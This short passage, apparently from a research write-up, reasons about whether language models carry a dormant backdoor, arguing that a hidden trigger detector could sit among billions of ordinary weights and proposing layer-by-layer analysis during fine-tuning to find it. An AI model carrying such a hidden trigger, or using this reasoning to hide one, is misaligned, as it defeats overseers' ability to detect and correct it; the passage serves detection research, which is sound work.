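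The measured values rule out a completely dormant backdoor in these models, because one would give a product of zero. But the product sums contributions from billions of weights, most of which do ordinary language processing that the triggered response also needs, so a dormant detector could contribute nothing without changing the sign of the sum. Testing for a dormant detector would require breaking the product down by layer and component and tracking each part during fine-tuning.
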